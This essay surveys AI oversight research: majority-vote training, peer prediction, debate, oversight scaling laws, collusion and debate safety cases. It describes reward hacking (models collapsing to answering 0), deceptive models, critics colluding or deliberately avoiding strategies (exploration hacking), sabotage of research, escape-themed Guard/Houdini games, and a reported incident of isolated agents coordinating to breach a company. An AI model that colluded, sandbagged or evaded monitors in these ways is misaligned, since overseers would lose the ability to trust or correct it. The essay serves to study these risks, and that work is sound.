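If a vote is more accurate than a single answer, a developer can use the vote as a training reward. The model writes several answers to each question. Answers that match the most common one get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. This method needs no truth labels, so it meets the weak reading of "without explicit design".

A small example shows why training a model towards its own most common answers can work at first. Suppose that on six of ten questions a model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other four it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer more often. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 60%, because its first attempt now matches what a vote among many samples would have chosen before training. But on the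 four harder questions accuracy falls from 30% to zero, because the model now always gives the wrong answer that used to be most common.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards one, whether or not that answer is right. That result treats each question separately. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks at whole batches of questions to explain why majority votes can sometimes replace verified answers. It proposes that wrong votes do more damage when their errors have something in common than when they push the model's weights in unrelated directions.

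Models can converge on giving the same answer to everything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sugar were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated problem about a spinning wheel. All the samples earned full reward because they all gave 0.

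*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that majority-vote training inevitably leads to this collapse, because the same weights produce the answers to every question. It proposes updating the model only on its reasoning, not on the final answer. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder version in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest. The model's answers became uniform much faster with a voting reward than with a reward for correct answers, but the extra agreement did not improve accuracy.

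The training algorithm can speed this up. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread. If a share *v* of the answers match the majority, then

matching answer: +√((1 − *v*)/*v*), dissenting answer: −√(*v*/(1 − *v*)).

When seven of eight answers match, each matching answer gets +0.38 and the odd one out gets −2.65. When 63 of 64 match, they get +0.13 and −7.94. If the odd one out is the only correct answer, it is therefore penalised more as the group gets closer to unanimous. *JURY-RL* (2026) makes this point, and it uses the vote only to propose an answer, bringing back an outside check, a formal proof, to confirm it.

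Rewarding agreement turns the contest into a coordination game. If every other sample answers 0, a sample that answers 68.4 loses its reward, so answering 0 is an equilibrium. Giving the true answer is also an equilibrium, but the reward does not favour it over 0.

### Paying for information instead of agreement

Peer prediction tries to fix this by rewarding only the agreement that nobody could have predicted. Economists developed it to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, the "expert", predicts one model's answer, called the target, before and after seeing another model's answer, called the source. The source earns

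log P(target | source) − log P(target).

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, "yes" and "no" are equally common, and the models' honest answers match 80% of the time. After seeing one model answer "yes", the expert raises the probability that the other will answer "yes" from 50% to 80%. A match therefore scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and a mismatch scores log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92.

| What the two models do | Average score for each |
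|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.19 |
| One answers honestly and the other reverses its answers | −0.64 |
| Both reverse their answers | 0.19 |
| Both always say "yes", and the expert expects this | 0 |
| Both always say "yes", but the expert still expects honest answers | 0.47 |

Under Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, adapted from earlier work, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. They assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. The experts are also rewarded for accurate predictions, so at equilibrium they can't keep predicting honest answers from models that always answer "yes".

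The theorem doesn't eliminate the bad equilibria. Always saying "yes" is still an equilibrium, because a lone honest model can't help anyone predict a constant answer. It earns no reward, but training could get stuck there. Reversing every answer scores exactly the same as honesty, so we can't distinguish them by score alone. Honest answers can also be wrong, since two models with the same misconception can report it sincerely and predict each other well.

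A second theorem doesn't assume shared beliefs, but it requires enough models and experts. For four-option multiple-choice questions, I calculate that it needs about 1,500 models and 1,500 experts to hold to within 0.1 with 95% probability. This assumes that the two measures of how much beliefs vary add up to 2. The training experiment used four models and one expert.

That experiment still worked surprisingly well. Qiu and colleagues first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then had four copies of Llama answer questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and used SmolLM, a model with only 135 million parameters, as the expert. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and more of it than training on the verdicts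 of a seven-billion-parameter judge. The same training did little to make an ordinary Llama model more truthful.

The scores' correlation with accuracy also varied by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics to close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Smaller experts often did better than larger ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source because it can't work out the answer alone, so an honest source helps it more.

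Most of the models in the training experiment were honest. When at least two of the four models were deceptive and the expert was a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still tended to score higher, though less clearly when three of the four models were deceptive. The theorems apply when a model deceives alone, but not when several models agree on a lie.

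The last row of the table seems to me to show the bigger problem for training, because the expert in these experiments was fixed. Suppose two models learn to recite the same strange passage in answer to every question. A fixed expert would find the passage very unlikely by itself and very likely after seeing it once, so both models would score far higher than honest ones. This could happen without the models planning it, just as Qwen answered 0 without planning to. Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of answers, so their model couldn't discover such a trick. Reinforcement learning on the live score would make that possible, though updating the expert as the models change might prevent it.

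## Would it still work if the models far outstripped the judge, or colluded?

In the halving argument, it doesn't matter how far the debaters outstrip the judge, because the judge only has to check one step. Experiments have mostly tested smaller gaps in ability. In Kenton and colleagues' main runs, for example, the judge could solve about two thirds of the test problems alone. Much stronger debaters might find tricks the judge can't recognise, or stop opposing each other.

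### Measuring the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini, from getting past it. Each model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. With ratings *G* and *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

so a player with a 400-point lead wins ten games out of eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

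| Game | What the Guard has to do | As general ability rises | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among the players | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing both | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
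| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guards improve, Houdinis stay mostly level | 9.4% |

The last column allows for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. The oversight works only if every stage succeeds. Suppose Guards rate 400 points above equally able Houdinis, and each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. A Guard facing a Houdini with 400 points more general ability wins half the time. With one model in between, the Guard wins each stage 76% of the time and both stages 58% of the time. With two in between, the chance of winning all three stages drops to 56%.

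If the debaters' rating stays flat as the models get stronger, a slightly stronger debater is as hard to judge as a much stronger one, so stages don't help in debate. The first stage is as difficult as the whole jump, and each later stage adds another chance to fail. The 51.7% is therefore probably close to the judge's success rate in a single debate. Debate's lead over the other games is less impressive than it looks, because a coin flip would pick the correct side half the time.

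The flat rating is more encouraging, since it suggests that stronger debaters don't fool a given judge more often. Engels and colleagues expected this because debate is adversarial, presumably since a stronger liar also faces a stronger opponent. The result comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two other question sets gave a similar pattern, but on a fourth, BoolQ, stronger judges did hardly any better than weaker ones. Some of the stronger judges' improvement may also come from already knowing more of the answers, rather than from debate. The players were existing models that nobody had trained to win these games.

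Google DeepMind's weakened-judge runs did involve training, and proposers still improved when the judge was unlikely to solve the problems alone. But their solutions were short enough for the judge to read in full. In the Buenos Aires study, the small Gemma judge did about as well as guessing when it judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A wide gap in ability between the models and the judge is therefore more dangerous when the judge can't check anything for itself.

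### Persuasive models and human judges

Human judges may face a similar problem. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, then rated their agreement again.

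The 56 elite debaters in the study, including four world champions, moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. Many of them later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

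The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics runs also needed a word limit to keep it from overwhelming the judge.

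No one in the study heard an AI argue the other side, so the participants were more like judges in consultancy than judges in debate. In a debate, two equally persuasive AIs may largely offset each other's influence. The study also measured changes in people's opinions about policies, not whether they ended up with true beliefs, so it can't show how often a human judge would pick the wrong side of a debate.

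It does suggest that a human judge depends heavily on the opponent making a real effort. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. If a critic stays quiet or can't find the flaw, the judge faces a persuader at least this strong without help.

### Why would opponents collude?

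Suppose a proposer gives a deliberately wrong answer. If the critic exposes it, the critic gets 0.9 and the proposer gets 0.1. If the critic stays silent, those rewards are swapped. The total is 1 either way, so the critic loses exactly what the proposer gains from the silence, and no deal between them can leave both better off.

Repeating the game doesn't change this by itself. If the two models take turns in each role, each averages a score of 0.5 whether they expose each other or not. Colluding helps them only if they also have a goal that the scores don't measure, such as getting sabotage past the judge.

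Suppose each model values the sabotage at 0.5. In a single round, the critic still does better by exposing the answer, which earns it 0.9, than by keeping quiet, which is worth 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. But over many rounds in alternating roles, two models that protect each other average 1.0 each per round, while two that expose each other average 0.5. If one breaks the arrangement, the other can retaliate by exposing it in later rounds. If each valued the sabotage at more than 0.8, the critic would keep quiet even in a single round.

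In ordinary training, models don't remember earlier contests, so they couldn't punish a betrayal in this way. But collusion might not need punishment when one model plays both roles, because the two copies share weights. Each copy can expect the other to reason as it does, so a copy that decides to keep quiet as critic can expect the same treatment as proposer. The copies don't need to exchange messages to collude like this.

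Training works against such a pact. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm reinforces the critiques that most reduce the proposer's votes, so critiques that expose an error the others omit become more common. If each solution gets eight critiques and each has a 1% chance of exposing the error, at least one will do so for about 8% of solutions. But if the chance is one in a million, this happens about once in 125,000 solutions, and the pact could last a very long time.

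A model might deliberately keep that chance low. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it. A critic could do this by never using an argument it didn't want people to learn about.

Kenton and colleagues accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could easily collude. They propose starting debate training before the models are misaligned enough to collude, then training in a way that doesn't reward small steps towards collusion. They would also train the models for debate before using debate to catch bad behaviour in a finished system.

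This is reasonable, but it depends largely on the starting model not already colluding. Developers would need some evidence of that, and they can't get it from debate if collusion is what is in doubt. Other stages of training could also give a model goals it didn't have at the start.

Economists have begun to study the problem without assuming that the models start out well behaved. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) examines how to reward AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. In its framework, an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. Similarly, a critic can pretend to have missed a bug, but it can't produce an input that crashes the program without finding a bug. One of the paper's stylised examples makes several agents compete by linking their rewards. The work is preliminary and theoretical.

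There is already evidence that models can coordinate when developers mean to keep them apart. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) recounts an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to that report, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents used a shared message board during an operation against the company Hugging Face. This isn't a debate result, because the agents weren't opponents in a zero-sum game and none lost reward by cooperating.

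### The debate safety case

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside an AI company. They consider the danger that the model sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

One copy of the model advises the company's researchers but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Debate training continues throughout so the model doesn't become less honest as the questions it gets change.

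The argument depends on a chain of claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A good game | At equilibrium, nearly all answers are correct | Partial: theorems that depend on strong assumptions, and gains on competition mathematics |
| Training that converges | The models get close to a global equilibrium | Weak: accuracy levelled off, which a local equilibrium would also explain |
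| Adequate exploration | The models aren't avoiding strategies that would earn more | None: nobody knows how to guarantee this |
| Few enough errors | Errors stay rare during use, and a few of them do little harm | Mostly theoretical, and dependent on the data centre being secure |

The first link requires a protocol that handles obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, which works only for stable arguments. They point out that instability isn't directly a safety problem, because the protocol would return no answer instead of a false one. But the protocol would be of little use if most research questions had no stable argument. The first link also requires human verdicts to be reliable enough, so the sketch leaves out questions involving value judgements.

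For exploration, they suggest continuing to train the critic while freezing the proposer. If the proposer's reward barely falls, they would count that as evidence that the proposer hadn't been avoiding better strategies. But a critic that avoided a strong attack during the original training might avoid it here too, and the proposer's reward would then stay high for the wrong reason. They also suggest sampling many outputs from a trusted model and using the best ones to estimate how much reward the main model should be able to reach. They strongly expect that a real guarantee will require new methods for looking inside the model.

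The last link relies on what they call a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do much damage. Let *L* be the most that one decision can cost and *k* the number of decisions before the next round of training. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most on the order of

*L* × *k* × √*T*.

The average loss per decision therefore shrinks as *T* grows. If *k* is 100 and *T* is one million, the average is at most about a tenth of *L*, ignoring constants. That is tolerable if the worst decision wastes a day of computing, but not if it leaks the model's weights. The objective that debate supplies is also imperfect, and its errors add to this loss.

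A low average error rate doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. A model that is wrong 1% of the time could make random mistakes on routine questions, or it could concentrate its errors in the few experiments that decide whether its successor is safe. The sketch addresses this by using the offline data centre and regular resets to limit the effects of any answer. The Hugging Face episode shows the risk of relying on containment, since those agents reached a real company's systems from an evaluation. According to the public account that MINT Research summarises, monitors that read the agents' reasoning would have alerted security more than a day before the breach, but nobody was running them.

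*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment safety cases borrow their name and basic idea from safety-critical industries but depart from how those industries use them. In those industries, a safety case helps engineers find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues do plan for training and monitoring during deployment, so the criticism applies only partly to their sketch. But the sketch relies mostly on a theorem about training, and much less on what the company would do after discovering sabotage.

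Buhl and colleagues themselves don't think anyone can currently make a strong argument this way. Even if a developer were 90% sure of each of the four links, and the doubts were independent, the probability that all four hold would be only 66%. They suggest combining debate with separate arguments, such as tests that tempt the model to misbehave and evidence from its internal workings.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

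At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving, who led the original work on debate, discussed these methods with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about superhuman AI. Their 90-minute conversation (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*) covers the difficulty of aligning superintelligence and then scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise models whose work people can't fully check.

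Yudkowsky began by saying that he expects current human institutions, or anything close to them, to be unable to align superintelligence. Irving used a hand signal the two had agreed on to show that he strongly disagreed.

But Irving doesn't think current methods are good enough. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, he said that none of the methods in use definitely works at scale. He also said that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that the right time to slow AI development has already come. Yudkowsky's view also implies that no existing method is enough, so the two disagree about whether people can find one that is.

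Irving hopes to study superintelligence before it exists, by writing mathematical models of it and designing small experiments around the obstacles they reveal. This is part of the plan for Resolution, the research organisation he co-founded. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said obfuscated arguments could be a problem even for superintelligent debaters, which might find the evidence for a claim much more easily than the decisive evidence against it.

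Irving considers success with today's models only limited evidence. He says people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points, whereas models lose accuracy after a couple of turns. He also distrusts the assumption that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Around 2022, he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

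Other researchers who helped develop debate are also cautious. Paul Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That estimate covers every current approach, not debate in particular.

A few more points of accuracy on mathematics problems would therefore do little to settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Irving. A protocol that provably handles obfuscated arguments, under conditions that real research questions meet, would be much stronger evidence for Irving's side. Yudkowsky's side would be favoured if every new protocol needed an assumption that fails on the important questions.

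Researchers could also test collusion directly by training two copies of a model to ignore each other's planted errors, then seeing whether debate training stops the collusion and how rare honest critiques have to be before training fails to find them. They could repeat this with weaker and weaker judges. Collusion that survived would be serious evidence against relying on competition. If training reliably ended it, the result would support Google DeepMind's view that training can prevent collusion, at least for models that aren't deliberately avoiding the critiques that would expose them.
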